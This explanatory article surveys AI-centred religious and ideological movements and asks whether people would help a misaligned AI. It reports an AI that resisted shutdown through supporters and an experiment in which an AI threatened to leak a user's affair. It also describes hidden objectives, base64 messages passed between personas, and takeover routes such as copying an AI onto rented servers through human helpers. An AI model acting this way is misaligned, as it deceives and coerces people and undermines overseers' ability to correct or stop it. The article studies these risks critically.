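# Religious and ideological movements that might side with an AI system

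## What does it mean to rally behind an AI system?

Since the 2010s, religious and ideological movements have grown up around artificial intelligence (AI). An engineer founded a church, Way of the Future, to worship a future AI. Effective accelerationists, whose movement began in 2022, want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Successionists hold that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Other people campaign to keep a particular model they use available. These movements interest people who study the risks of AI, who worry that some humans might knowingly side with an AI system if it came to pursue aims that conflict with human interests.

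No movement is known to have helped a hostile AI system take power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by an international team, still describes loss of control as a hypothesised scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. The review mentions that some people might weaken human control on purpose, because they believe less control would be better or because they have grown attached to an AI, but it reports great uncertainty about how common such motives are. Researchers can study the movements that exist today, but any account of what followers would do for a hostile AI system is partly a forecast, because the system is still hypothetical.

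### AI systems and misalignment

The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition covers even a spam filter, but the systems that attract followers are mostly chatbots and agents built on large general-purpose models. An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal with little human supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary chatbot that can tell a traveller which train to catch, and an agent that books the ticket. An AI system in this sense is a particular model or set of agents that its operator could in principle switch off, unlike AI technology in general, which nobody can switch off or take orders from.

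A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This can happen without malice, because developers train a model instead of writing out its aims line by line, and training can instil an aim that is close to the intended one but later leads to different behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but did not make the systems correct more often.

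Researchers also use "misaligned" more loosely. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates several meanings, including one in which a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. A system that faithfully carried out a tyrant's orders might count as misaligned in that sense, though it would not in the narrower one. People who helped it would really be helping the tyrant, which is an old problem.

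Misalignment does not require consciousness either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the idea that a misaligned AI must be conscious to pose a threat as a common misconception. The danger to other people depends on what the system does, though its followers may care a great deal about whether it feels anything.

### Why a misaligned AI would need people

More power, more resources and a better chance of survival would help an AI system reach almost any goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* attributes this argument to many earlier writers. People currently hold most of the power and resources, some of which are hard to take by cleverness alone.

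Legal standing is the clearest case. The neuroscientist Hoel (2026) points out in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that legal persons can vote, hold office, own property and open bank accounts. AI systems are not legal persons, and some American legislators want to keep it that way. According to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted bans. A bill before the Missouri House of Representatives would also void any appointment of an AI system as a company officer and stop it from owning property or financial accounts. Such laws do little to stop a person from signing as director, holding the account and presenting an AI system's decisions as their own.

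An AI system without a robot also needs people to do physical work, and it can already hire them. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people to run physical errands. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid a person to bring more beer. Within two weeks of its launch, the site reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Semafor put the number of job ads at just over 11,000. The two counts may come from different weeks, and signing up is free, but they suggest dozens of willing workers for every job. If so, an AI system with money would need believers for physical errands only when hired workers refuse the work, or abandon it once they learn what it is for.

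Political protection is harder for an AI system to buy, because people make the laws that determine whether a company or government may shut it down. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that legal personhood for today's leading AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. Several well-known figures, including Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, fear that rights for AI would interfere with an off-switch. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, disagree. They argue that American law would allow a compulsory off-switch even for an AI with fundamental rights, in almost every case that matters for safety, provided that the suspension is reversible and the operator stores the system's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and current state.

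Their position also shows that someone can support AI rights without siding with any AI system against other people. A misaligned AI might still benefit from sincere campaigners who would be appalled by its actual aims.

### Four kinds of helper

People who might help an AI system differ in whether they know who they are helping and for what purpose, and in whether they would help without reward or threat.

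| Kind of helper | Knows whom and what the help serves | Would help without reward or threat |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Yes | Yes, out of belief in the AI system or its cause |
| Paid | Yes | No, helps for money or other personal gain |
| Coerced | Yes | No, helps under threat |
| Unwitting | No | Unknown, since the person never chose to help the AI system |

The first question is whether a helper knows whom the work serves. A freelancer who doesn't know is an unwitting helper, even if an AI system pays them.

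A person could side with an AI system through a small act, such as lending it their name and bank card. For example, a misaligned AI that its developer plans to shut down might need a rented server on which to keep a copy of itself. Cloud companies often check their customers' identities, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed such checks among the steps that models could not reliably complete. Models have improved a good deal since, but borrowing a real person's name and bank card may still be easier than forging them.

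A committed helper knows what the server is for, opens the account in her own name and pays from her savings. She thinks that the system deserves to survive and that the people who want it shut down are wrong. A paid helper knows as much and does the same for a fee, but stops paying the rent when the fee stops. A coerced helper rents the server because the system has found evidence of his affair and threatens to send it to his wife. Krook cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to leak information about a user's affair. An unwitting helper answers an ad from what looks like a small software firm and sets up the hosting account, as she has done for dozens of clients.

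The cloud company's records would look much the same whether the helper was unwitting, coerced, paid or committed. The four would react differently if an investigator phoned and explained what was on the server. The unwitting helper would probably be horrified and close the account. The coerced helper may be relieved, if the investigator can protect him. The paid helper would weigh the money against the risk. The committed helper already knows what is on the server, so he would learn only that somebody has noticed.

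In English law, an "innocent agent" is someone who unknowingly carries out a crime for another person, and Krook applies the idea to workers whom AI agents hire. An AI agent can break a project into pieces so small that each looks harmless, and a worker who sees only one piece has no reason to suspect the rest. But a worker who senses that something is wrong and deliberately avoids asking may lose the law's protection, because courts can treat wilful ignorance as a guilty state of mind.

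Real people will not always fit one row of the table. A believer who is paid for the work is still a committed helper if she would do it unpaid. A hired helper may come to believe in the cause. The hardest person to classify is a devotee whom the system has deceived. He knowingly helps the system and would do it unpaid, but he thinks its goal is to cure diseases when its goal is something else, so he is committed to the system but unwitting about its purpose. This may also be the most likely case. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* includes the argument that a misaligned AI would have an incentive to hide its true objective until humans could no longer interfere. That incentive would apply to its admirers as well as its overseers.

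### Admiration, belief and loyalty

People who speak warmly of AI may hold any of four attitudes. They may admire it, as a programmer admires a model that does in a minute what took her all week. They may think it superior to humans, either at certain tasks or in a deeper way that gives it greater worth. They may want it to succeed humanity, or they may be ready to help it against other people.

There is little evidence that these are successive steps from admiration to treason, and counterexamples are easy to find. Chess players have long accepted that computers play better than they do, but feel no duty towards the computers. Some of the people who warn most loudly about AI are worried because they think very highly of its abilities. A successionist may want the handover to be slow, lawful and agreed. Somebody who loves a companion chatbot may hide a copy from the company that wants to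 delete it, while regarding it as fragile and in no way superior and having no opinion about the future of intelligence.

Loose language makes the four hard to tell apart. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, told TechRadar in *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* that what one person takes as a metaphor another may take as a fundamental truth, so a remark about "god-like" AI can start as admiration and be repeated, in the same words, as worship. Critics also group them together. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) uses the label "AI collaborationists" both for the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who said that people should give AIs "every advantage" and bow out when they can no longer contribute, and for specialists who automate other people's jobs for money. Sutton's remark expresses a wish for succession, which the specialists may not share,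 and neither case involves helping a particular AI system to defeat anyone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* explains that Christian theologians divided faith into *fides* (accepting that something is true), *fiducia* (an emotional bond of trust) and *fidelitas* (commitment to a path of action). Opinions about AI's superiority or destiny are a matter of *fides*, and many users' feelings about their chatbot are a matter of *fiducia*. A committed helper needs *fidelitas* towards a particular system.

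The number of people who believe in AI's destiny is a poor guide to how many would help a particular system. Belief in AI in general does not settle which system deserves support, and it can be a reason to refuse the one seeking help. A successionist who hopes for wise and flourishing successors to humanity has good reason to distrust a system that lies to its developers and urgently seeks a server. That system might be a poor successor, and helping it might spoil the chances of a better one. Loyalty to a particular system can survive the discovery that its aims are bad, as loyalty to a friend or leader sometimes does, but it may not extend to a rival model or even to the next version of the same one.

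### What makes a movement quasi-religious

Scholars of religion do not agree on what a religion is, so "quasi-religious" has more than one meaning. Robbins, in *Quasi-Religions*, credits the concept to the sociologist Arthur Greil, who used it for groups that deal with the sacred but do not seem plainly religious to their members or the public, such as Alcoholics Anonymous. Another approach is to count a group's religious features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with five: belief in beings or powers beyond the empirical world, ethical norms, worship rituals, benefits members expect from taking part, and a sense of being a distinct community. A group with any three would be a borderline religion, and a group with two might be a quasi-religion.

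A movement around AI is quasi-religious to the extent that it has four main features, whether or not any of its members believe in a god. The first is an ultimate purpose that members rank above their other values, which is roughly how the theologian Paul Tillich defined religion itself. The second is a sacred object, which members set apart and treat as beyond ordinary criticism. It could be a current AI model or one that nobody has built yet. The third is community, which the sociologist Émile Durkheim considered central to religion because he thought religion unites people into a single moral community. The fourth is a duty to act that comes with membership.

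Most use of AI for spiritual or emotional ends falls well short of rallying behind it. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, now turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice. Shipley, a religion scholar, thinks a chatbot can become a personal guru whose authority grows one user at a time. These users may have found a source of meaning, but they have no shared creed, congregation or membership, and nobody has told them that they owe the chatbot anything.

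Of the signs that a group has rallied behind an AI, the duties it gives its members bear most directly on whether they would help a misaligned one. These duties vary widely. A group may ask its members to meditate with a chatbot every morning, or it could ask them to keep the chatbot running against its owner's wishes.

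## What was Way of the Future, and what became of it?

Way of the Future was the first known organisation to set out to worship an AI. It also asked its followers to be friendly to machines before machines came to power. Its founder, Anthony Levandowski, was an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo. He was rich and well known, so his church drew far more press than its size would explain. Nearly all of that coverage is based on a handful of filings and interviews.

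### A quiet filing

Levandowski incorporated the church in California in 2015, without publicity. Its purpose, quoted in a University of Chicago Divinity School essay, was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and to better society by understanding and worshipping it. Epstein writes in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Levandowski told the U.S. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) the faith would focus on the "realization, acceptance, and worship" of such a Godhead. Under both descriptions, followers would help create their god as well as worship it.

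The church reported no income, spending, assets or charitable activities in 2015, according to its tax return on Siviq, a website that republishes the returns of American nonprofits. The return lists Levandowski as dean, working five hours a week, with John Gardner as secretary and Lior Ron as treasurer and chief executive, each working three. None of them drew a salary. Hackett (2017), in *The Self-Driving Car Engineer Uber Fired After Google Sued Worships AI—Literally*, found that state filings instead named Levandowski as chief executive. Ron, who had founded the self-driving truck company Otto with Levandowski, told Forbes in October 2017 that he had not known he had a role in the church.

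The type of return is also odd, because the accountants used the form for private foundations, and American churches do not have to file an annual return. They sent it in on 31 October 2017, almost two years after the period it covered and about a month after Wired magazine revealed that the church existed.

Levandowski then explained himself at length to the journalist Mark Harris for *Inside the First Church of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2017), which Wired published that November. Eternity News' *One robot to rule us all* reports that he planned a gospel, called "The Manual", and a physical place of worship. In the same month, Brean (2017) wrote that the religion had no church, worshippers, doctrine, scripture or rituals. Brean slightly overstated the lack of doctrine, since the church had a one-page manifesto online, but nobody seems to have contradicted the rest.

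### Closure and relaunch

The church held about $175,000 by 2017 and did very little with it. Siviq's figures imply that in 2019 it took in one dollar and spent nothing. Levandowski dissolved it at the end of 2020, according to the state and federal records cited in Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). The news came out only in February 2021, so some accounts date the closure to that month.

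The Independent reported that he donated $175,172 of the church's money to the Legal Defense Fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. Siviq shows the church's assets falling by the same amount in 2020, from $175,172 to zero. It shows only $33,674 in expenses for that year, but it has not yet extracted the full return, so the rest of the donation may appear in the missing part.

Levandowski said that the Black Lives Matter movement had inspired him to give the money away and that he still supported the church's mission, according to Futurism's *Artificial Intelligence-Worshipping Church Officially Shuts Down*. Futurism also noted that the church had never had a building, rituals or gatherings. In 2020, a judge sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from Google. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. When The Next Web (2021) covered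 the subject that May, he showed no interest in reviving the church.

Levandowski revived Way of the Future in November 2023, on a Bloomberg programme about AI. Business Insider reported him as saying the new church already had "a couple thousand people" who were trying to build a "spiritual connection" with AI. Several other outlets repeated the number, but all took it from that interview. Levandowski gave no membership list and did not explain what counted as joining, so the figure could refer to a congregation or to people who had once entered an email address on a website.

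There is no public evidence that Way of the Future was active in 2025 or 2026. No services, publications, new membership figures or new plans have been reported. The latest tax return in Siviq's records is for 2020 and belongs to the dissolved organisation. A new church would not have to file one, so the lack of later returns proves little by itself. People could also be meeting in private. But a group with thousands of active members would normally leave some trace in three years, and none is easy to find.

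### Why call it a god?

Levandowski told Wired that no word other than god would suit something "a billion times smarter than the smartest human", though he did not mean a god that makes lightning or causes hurricanes. By 2023 he was also speaking of "things that can see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and that might guide people as a god would, according to CathNews NZ's *Former Google engineer’s AI church* (2023). DailyAI's *Levandowski relaunches his “Way of the Future” AI church* reports that he thinks every religion has some idea of God, and that a vastly more intelligent AI would give this idea a physical form.

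Two of these qualities, knowing everything and being everywhere, are traditional attributes of God, but Levandowski's definition leaves out another, goodness. He said only that the AI would "maybe" help people, and his definition does not require it to care about them. A misaligned AI would therefore qualify as a god just as easily as a benevolent one if it were intelligent enough. Great intelligence is a good reason to take a system seriously, and perhaps to fear it, but it does not show that anyone owes the system obedience.

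The church's other main idea was a transition of power. Eternity News describes this as a handover from people to machines, and the church's critics generally read it that way. The wording on the church's website, quoted in HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision*, was milder. It described a "peaceful and respectful transition" in which control of the planet would pass from people to "people + 'machines'". Taken literally, that means people would share power with machines, which falls short of successionism.

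The church wanted to educate people about a technology that would "relatively soon" surpass human abilities, and to help machines join society without confrontation. It said little about how people and machines would share control, and did not explain who would decide when they disagreed. If machines really become a billion times smarter than people, the two may not share control for long. Levandowski seems to have seen this, because he compared humanity's future position to that of animals today. He asked whether people would rather be pets or livestock, and although pets live better, neither group is in control.

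### The argument for early goodwill

The best-known line of the manifesto was that "it may be important for machines to see who is friendly to their cause". Levandowski did not set out the reasoning formally, but it seems to go like this:

1. People will build an AI far more intelligent than any human.
2. That AI will have great power over how people live.
3. It will be able to find out who helped it and who stood in its way.
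4. It will treat those who helped it better than the others.
5. Helping now costs little compared with what is at stake.
6. So people should help now.

The first two steps are forecasts, and experts disagree about both. The third is easy to accept, because most people leave a long trail of posts, payments and messages. The problem with the argument is its fourth step.

People reward past help partly because they will need help again. A firm that cheats its workers, for example, struggles to hire new ones. While a misaligned AI was still weak, it would have good reason to promise rewards, because people who expected one would be more likely to help it. Once it controlled the planet, it would have little reason to keep those promises, because it would no longer need help and looking after its old supporters would use up resources it could put toward its own aims.

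An AI might keep its promises if it still needed people, for example because it faced rival systems or hostile governments. It might also be grateful if its developers had trained it to be. But an AI with decent values would probably treat everyone well, so early supporters would gain little from having signed up.

Roko's Basilisk is a stranger defense of the fourth step. A user named Roko posted this thought experiment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In Epstein's telling, a future AI that wants to do as much good as possible also wants to exist as soon as possible, so it punishes everyone who heard about it and failed to do their utmost to create it. The punishment cannot change the past, but the idea is that people who foresee it will work harder, so an AI that reliably carries out the threat will exist sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, eventually banned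 discussion of the subject and said that it had psychologically harmed some readers.

For the threat to work, people today would have to predict the conduct of a mind that nobody has built, and then change their own behaviour because of that prediction. Hardly anyone can make the prediction or is inclined to act on it. If people mostly ignore the threat, an AI gains nothing from being the kind that carries it out. Epstein considers Way of the Future a belief community built around fear of an all-powerful artificial god and, like Axios, compares it to the Basilisk. Levandowski's version was gentler, though. The manifesto mentioned no punishment, and "may be important" is much milder than a threat of eternal torture.

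Even if some future AI would reward its helpers, another might penalise them. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and critics have long replied that the argument does not tell anyone which god to choose. The same problem arises here. Suppose that helping costs *c*. There is a probability *p* of a future AI that gives helpers a benefit *R*, and a probability *q* of a rival AI, or a human government, that imposes a loss *L* on them. Helping pays only if

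*pR* − *qL* > *c*.

Even if *R* is huge, *L* could be just as large, so the answer depends on whether *p* or *q* is bigger. Nobody has a good way to estimate either for systems that do not exist yet.

If thousands of people support an AI because they expect it to win, their support makes it more likely to win, perhaps when it would otherwise have failed. Each may be right that one person's help makes almost no difference, but together they could bring about the takeover they were trying to protect themselves from.

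A more modest case for goodwill does not depend on rewards. Developers train AI systems largely on what people write and how they rate the systems' answers, so how people treat AI today could have some influence on how later systems treat people. This may justify good manners and certainly justifies careful training, but it does not justify helping an AI escape its overseers.

The argument for early goodwill also mixes worship with prudence. A worshipper honours a god because the god deserves it, with or without a reward. Someone who helps an AI in the hope of later favours is a paid helper whose reward is delayed. Someone who helps because they fear what it will do to its opponents is closer to a coerced helper, even though no AI has threatened them. Neither is a committed helper, and both would have reason to change sides if the AI seemed to be losing. Their support would therefore be hardest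 to get while the AI was weak and most needed it. An AI that could tell who was friendly could presumably also tell who was helping out of self-interest.

### Faith, publicity or forum?

Some people suspected from the start that the church was a stunt. TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI* reported the view that it was a diversion from the legal fight between Waymo and Uber, in which Waymo accused Levandowski of taking its secrets to his next employer. The dates count against this as an explanation for the founding, because he incorporated the church in 2015 and Waymo did not sue until February 2017. He also kept quiet about the church for two years, which makes a publicity stunt less likely. The theory fits the Wired interview better, since he gave it during the lawsuit. But he did not keep up the publicity afterwards. Epstein tried many times between 2018 and 2021 to reach him for comment and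 never got a reply.

Others wondered whether the church was a tax dodge. Its officers were unpaid and its money went to a civil rights charity, so it is hard to see what its founder would have gained.

The evidence that Levandowski was sincere is that he said much the same thing in private filings in 2015, to a magazine in 2017 and on camera in 2023. Against this, Live Science's *Church that Worships AI God May Be the Way of the Future* quotes, at second hand, an unnamed engineer and former friend who recalled that Levandowski talked about robots taking over the world "in a military sense" and seemed to want to control the world through them. If that is accurate, he was more interested in owning a machine god than in serving one. But this is a single anonymous recollection, and the church's published texts contain nothing like it.

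Candi Cann, who teaches comparative religion at Baylor University, told the same outlet that Way of the Future looked more like a religious worldview than a religion, and that new practices might grow out of it. Cann also warned that speculation about Levandowski's motives rested on one mission statement. By 2023 Levandowski was describing something close to a discussion forum. He wanted to help people understand AI and to give more of them a voice in how society uses it. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) noted that he saw the church as a "mechanism" for shaping the public debate.

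Levandowski probably meant what he said but never built a religion around it. On paper the church had an ultimate purpose and a sacred object, but there is no good evidence that it had a community. The only duty it gave its followers was to be vaguely friendly towards machines. Its known texts contain no instruction to break a law, hide a model or resist a shutdown.

After the church closed, Buck's *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past* raised the possibility that worshipping AI is a dead end. The church's history is weak evidence for that, because it never held a service and so never tested whether people would attend. It was also at a disadvantage in 2017 because the AI it meant to worship did not exist yet. Newer groups have formed around chatbots that their followers can talk to.

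## What other movements have formed around AI systems?

The movements that have appeared since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are loyal to different things. Some revere an AI that nobody has built, while others are attached to a chatbot character or to one company's model. The object of a group's devotion therefore matters as much as its strength.

### Avowed religions

Theta Noir calls itself a "visionary collective" and awaits a superintelligence named MENA. Its *operating manual for the Birth of MENA* is a twelve-part guide to the symbols, chants and rituals that supposedly connect members to the "soon-to-be-born" mind. According to the encyclopedia entry *Theta Noir*, members expect MENA to be a benevolent, all-powerful overlord that will end inequality. Beth Singler classifies the group as a new religious movement, sociologists' neutral term for a recently founded religion.

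Theta Noir is partly an art project, so its members may be harder for a misaligned AI to recruit than their longing for an AI overlord suggests. By 2023 the group had turned its story into an online game with encrypted messages for players to decode. Coyne (2026) suggests in *AI nature cult* that the group plays with the religious tone of other people's enthusiasm about AI. In September 2024 it published a request to meet Pope Francis to discuss the future of AI, according to the Turkish website YZTD.

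YZTD also reports that the group claims unnamed "mediums" are in contact with MENA. A real AI system might therefore win over some followers by convincing them, or a medium, that it was MENA. There is no known case of this, and the group's size is unknown.

Followers of Robotheism believe that they have awakened a dormant God inside their chatbot, which gives them the title "spark bearer", according to *Social (Cult)ure*, a hostile opinion piece in the student newspaper The Link. The piece attributes the whole movement to "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions that develop in conversations with chatbots, but a columnist cannot diagnose strangers. Its description of followers also fits many people who think their chatbot has woken up and may never have heard of Robotheism, so the movement could be much smaller than the piece suggests.

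Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) describes devotees who think that "quasi-autonomous mythological entities" live inside large language models. Their religion has its own cryptocurrency token. Anyone who holds the token has a financial reason to promote the religion even if they don't believe in it, which makes it harder to tell who does.

### Crustafarianism, a religion for AI agents

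Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. It opened on 29 January 2026 and had a church by the next day, according to ForkLog. The owner of one agent wrote on X that the agent had designed a faith called Crustafarianism, written its theology and built its website while the owner slept. By morning the faith had 43 "prophets", all other agents.

The religion has five tenets and a scripture, "The Book of Molt", according to Fortune (2026). Under one tenet, "memory is sacred", agents should keep a record of everything. Under two others, they should welcome change and learn where other agents can see it, according to RealClearReligion's *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism* (2026). These tenets read like advice on running software. Other Moltbook posts mentioned "overthrowing" humans, but experts told Fortune that the alarm was overdone.

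People influenced all this, but nobody knows how much. They create the agents, can prompt them to be calm or aggressive, and upload them to the site (NPR, 2026). The lobster theme probably came from people as well, because OpenClaw, the software that runs many of the agents, was earlier named Clawd and then Moltbot. How much people contributed depends mainly on what the owners asked for, which is unknown. An owner who tells an agent to found a religion is more or less the religion's author, while one who only gives the agent an account has a much weaker claim. The founding owner's story fits the second case, but there are no other witnesses.

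Shaanan Cohney, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Melbourne, called Moltbook "amazing performative art" and doubted that bots would found a religion entirely on their own, according to Refresher. MIT Technology Review called the site "AI theatre", according to New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism*.

Moltbook's numbers are also less impressive than they look. In its first four days it gained 1.5 million registered accounts but only about 62,000 posts, so at most about 4% of accounts had started a discussion. The website of the Church of Molt lists 64 prophets, invites other agents to join by installing its software, and advertises an official token.

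Crustafarianism is weak evidence about human devotion because its members are programs. But if the owner's account is right, it shows that an agent can produce a scripture, a website and a recruiting pitch overnight, work that would once have taken a human founder months.

### Spiralism

Spiralism has human followers but seems to have begun with text that chatbots wrote. The software engineer Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand and then named the movement. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) found almost nothing like it before January 2025 and a sudden rise that April, mostly among people using GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model known for its warmth.

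The typical case starts with a long, personal conversation in which the chatbot begins to write as a named persona that has supposedly awakened. The user introduces the persona on Reddit and posts more and more of its text, until the user's earlier interests almost vanish from the account. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (Lopez, March 2026) reports that the user and persona then start a project in about 30% of cases. Some users spread "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others make "spores", collections of text that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it in a new chat or on another company's model. Users also set up forums and publish manifestos, sometimes in the hope that developers will train future models on them.

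The Spiral stands for AI unity, self-awareness and growth. Followers have a fairly clear duty to spread the message, and some personas give their user the title "Flamebearer". Lopez could not tell how much of this was one coherent ideology and how much was personas that kept returning to the same themes.

Some of the evidence points to the second explanation, that the ideas arose separately because chatbots produce similar text. Users were upset to find strangers posting what they had taken for their own private insights. Lopez also got similar behaviour from a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before Spiralism appeared, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026). Thousands of people may therefore use the same words without belonging to any group.

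Lopez estimated that Spiralism reached about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, but the number is very uncertain, and a case is not the same as a member. Rolling Stone, quoted in The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, described many believers as working together through Reddit and Discord, but Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, notes that many of the movement's accounts drew little or no response. Spiralism has no leader or firm hierarchy, according to dev.ua.

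Spiralism also depended heavily on one product, OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about the Spiral after OpenAI first withdrew the model in August 2025, and posts fell sharply again after the final withdrawal in February 2026. The other half were still active that summer.

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user, for example by feeding false beliefs. A commenter on the original post objected that the users might simply be altruists who think they are helping sentient beings in distress. Lopez agreed that altruism was part of it, but thought the chatbots' flattery had also given many users an inflated sense of their own importance. Either motive could produce a committed helper without pay or threats, but only as long as the user believes the persona. One user stopped believing after six months, when a newer model from another company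 challenged the persona's claims.

A few personas produced plans for a successor to human civilisation, which Lopez considered very silly. In a stranger case, two users were pasting messages back and forth between their personas. The messages switched to base64, a standard text encoding that people cannot read at a glance. Lopez decoded them and found rules that prohibited killing, a posting schedule and a list of roles for recruits. The users were devoted to their personas but presumably had no idea what they were passing on.

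### #Keep4o

#Keep4o is the clearest case of people organising for one model. In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people posted petitions, testimonials and protests (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*). One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers.

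The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it went ahead. It said newer models had gained the warmth and creativity people missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share probably understates the model's appeal, because people on the free version could not choose it. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, the figure Lopez assumed for 2025, 0.1% would still be 190,000 people. But most of them may simply have preferred the model and never joined a protest.

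Lai's study, presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human–computer interaction, is the best source on what the protesters wanted. Lai collected all 1,482 public English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of them. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained.

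About 13% of posts expressed practical dependence, for instance from people who had built their work around how the model usually behaved. About 27% expressed emotional attachment, and 6.3% expressed both. About 59% of posts fitted none of the ten themes. The emotional share depends on how broadly attachment is defined, because the broadest label, treating the model as more than a tool, applied to 33% of posts.

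Some users were attached only to GPT-4o. One wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Spiralists often try to move a persona to another company's model, but Lai found few accounts of this among the protesters. People who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o could not move it elsewhere, so they had to persuade OpenAI to keep the model available.

Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private complaints into demands for rights. A program searched the posts for phrases about lost choice and for language about rights, consent and fair treatment. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9% of the others. It appeared in 51.6% of the posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of these. Grief and friendship showed no clear link with lost choice. The study shows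 an association but cannot establish that the loss of choice caused the protest. The rights were also mainly those of users. A customer who says "I want to be able to pick who I talk to" is making a demand on a company and need not believe that the model has rights.

GPT-4o itself wrote some of the text in the human campaign to keep it running. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote of receiving many messages that asked for the model's return and were "clearly written by 4o". Lopez, who had first attributed the model's successful defence to luck, became less sure. A more ordinary explanation is that people who use a chatbot to write their emails will also use it to write their complaints. Nobody has shown that the model planned or coordinated anything.

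The forum essay *the alignment problem is upstream of the model* alleges that users sent death threats to OpenAI employees in the model's words. If so, some supporters went well beyond protest, but the allegation is little evidence of how the rest behaved.

### Campaigns for AI rights

Concern for an AI system's welfare can look like loyalty to it. Many Spiralists campaign for AI rights, and one "AI Bill of Rights" that Lopez found on Reddit lists ten, including rights to existence, autonomy, memory and refusal. An AI persona that wrote a similar bill said that AI does not need rights "to overthrow you" and asked for a future built on consent. This is a request for protection, but a misaligned AI would also have good reason to make it.

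Some of these demands could conflict with human control. An absolute right to exist would prevent a company from deleting a dangerous model, and a right to refuse might include refusing a shutdown. Others are easy to meet. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has committed to keeping its models' weights, which partly grants a right to exist without keeping any model running. As Alexander and Simon argued about the off-switch, people can protect an AI system's interests and still keep the power to stop it.

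Lopez cares about AI systems without taking their side. Lopez urges developers to remove Spiralist writing from their training data, but also archives personas for users who want to leave them and feel guilty about doing so.

### Devotion, protest and collective action

| Group | Belief | Loyalty to a system | Organisation | Known action against others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta Noir | A benevolent AI overlord is coming | To MENA, which does not exist yet | Art and ritual collective of unknown size | None |
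| Robotheism | God can awaken in a chatbot | Apparently to the follower's own chatbot | Loose and online, size unknown | None |
| Spiralism | AI personas are self-aware and the Spiral unites them | To a persona, often movable between models | No leader, perhaps 10,000 cases in 2025 | Spamming of online forums |
| Crustafarianism | Memory is sacred and change is good | None to a particular model | 64 agent "prophets" and a wider congregation of agents | None |
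| #Keep4o | GPT-4o is irreplaceable as a tool or companion | Strong, to one model | Hashtag campaign, 381 accounts in Lai's sample | Pressure on OpenAI, alleged death threats |
| AI-rights campaigners | AI systems may deserve protection | Varies, often to AI systems in general | Scattered, overlaps with Spiralism | None beyond advocacy |

Theta Noir, Robotheism and Spiralism show signs of devotion, though Theta Noir's is hard to separate from performance. #Keep4o was mainly a consumer protest with a devoted minority. Its members had paid for a product and wanted it back, and some also felt they had lost a friend.

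Members of most of these groups have done very little together. Theta Noir wrote to the Pope, and many Spiralists posted manifestos that hardly anyone answered. #Keep4o achieved more because its supporters faced the same loss on the same day and knew who could reverse it. Of the 598 replies in Lai's sample, 231 went to Altman's account. Their demand was also easy to grant, since OpenAI still had the model and only needed to offer it again. Six months later, OpenAI had decided that too few people used GPT-4o to justify keeping it in ChatGPT, despite its supporters' attachment to it.

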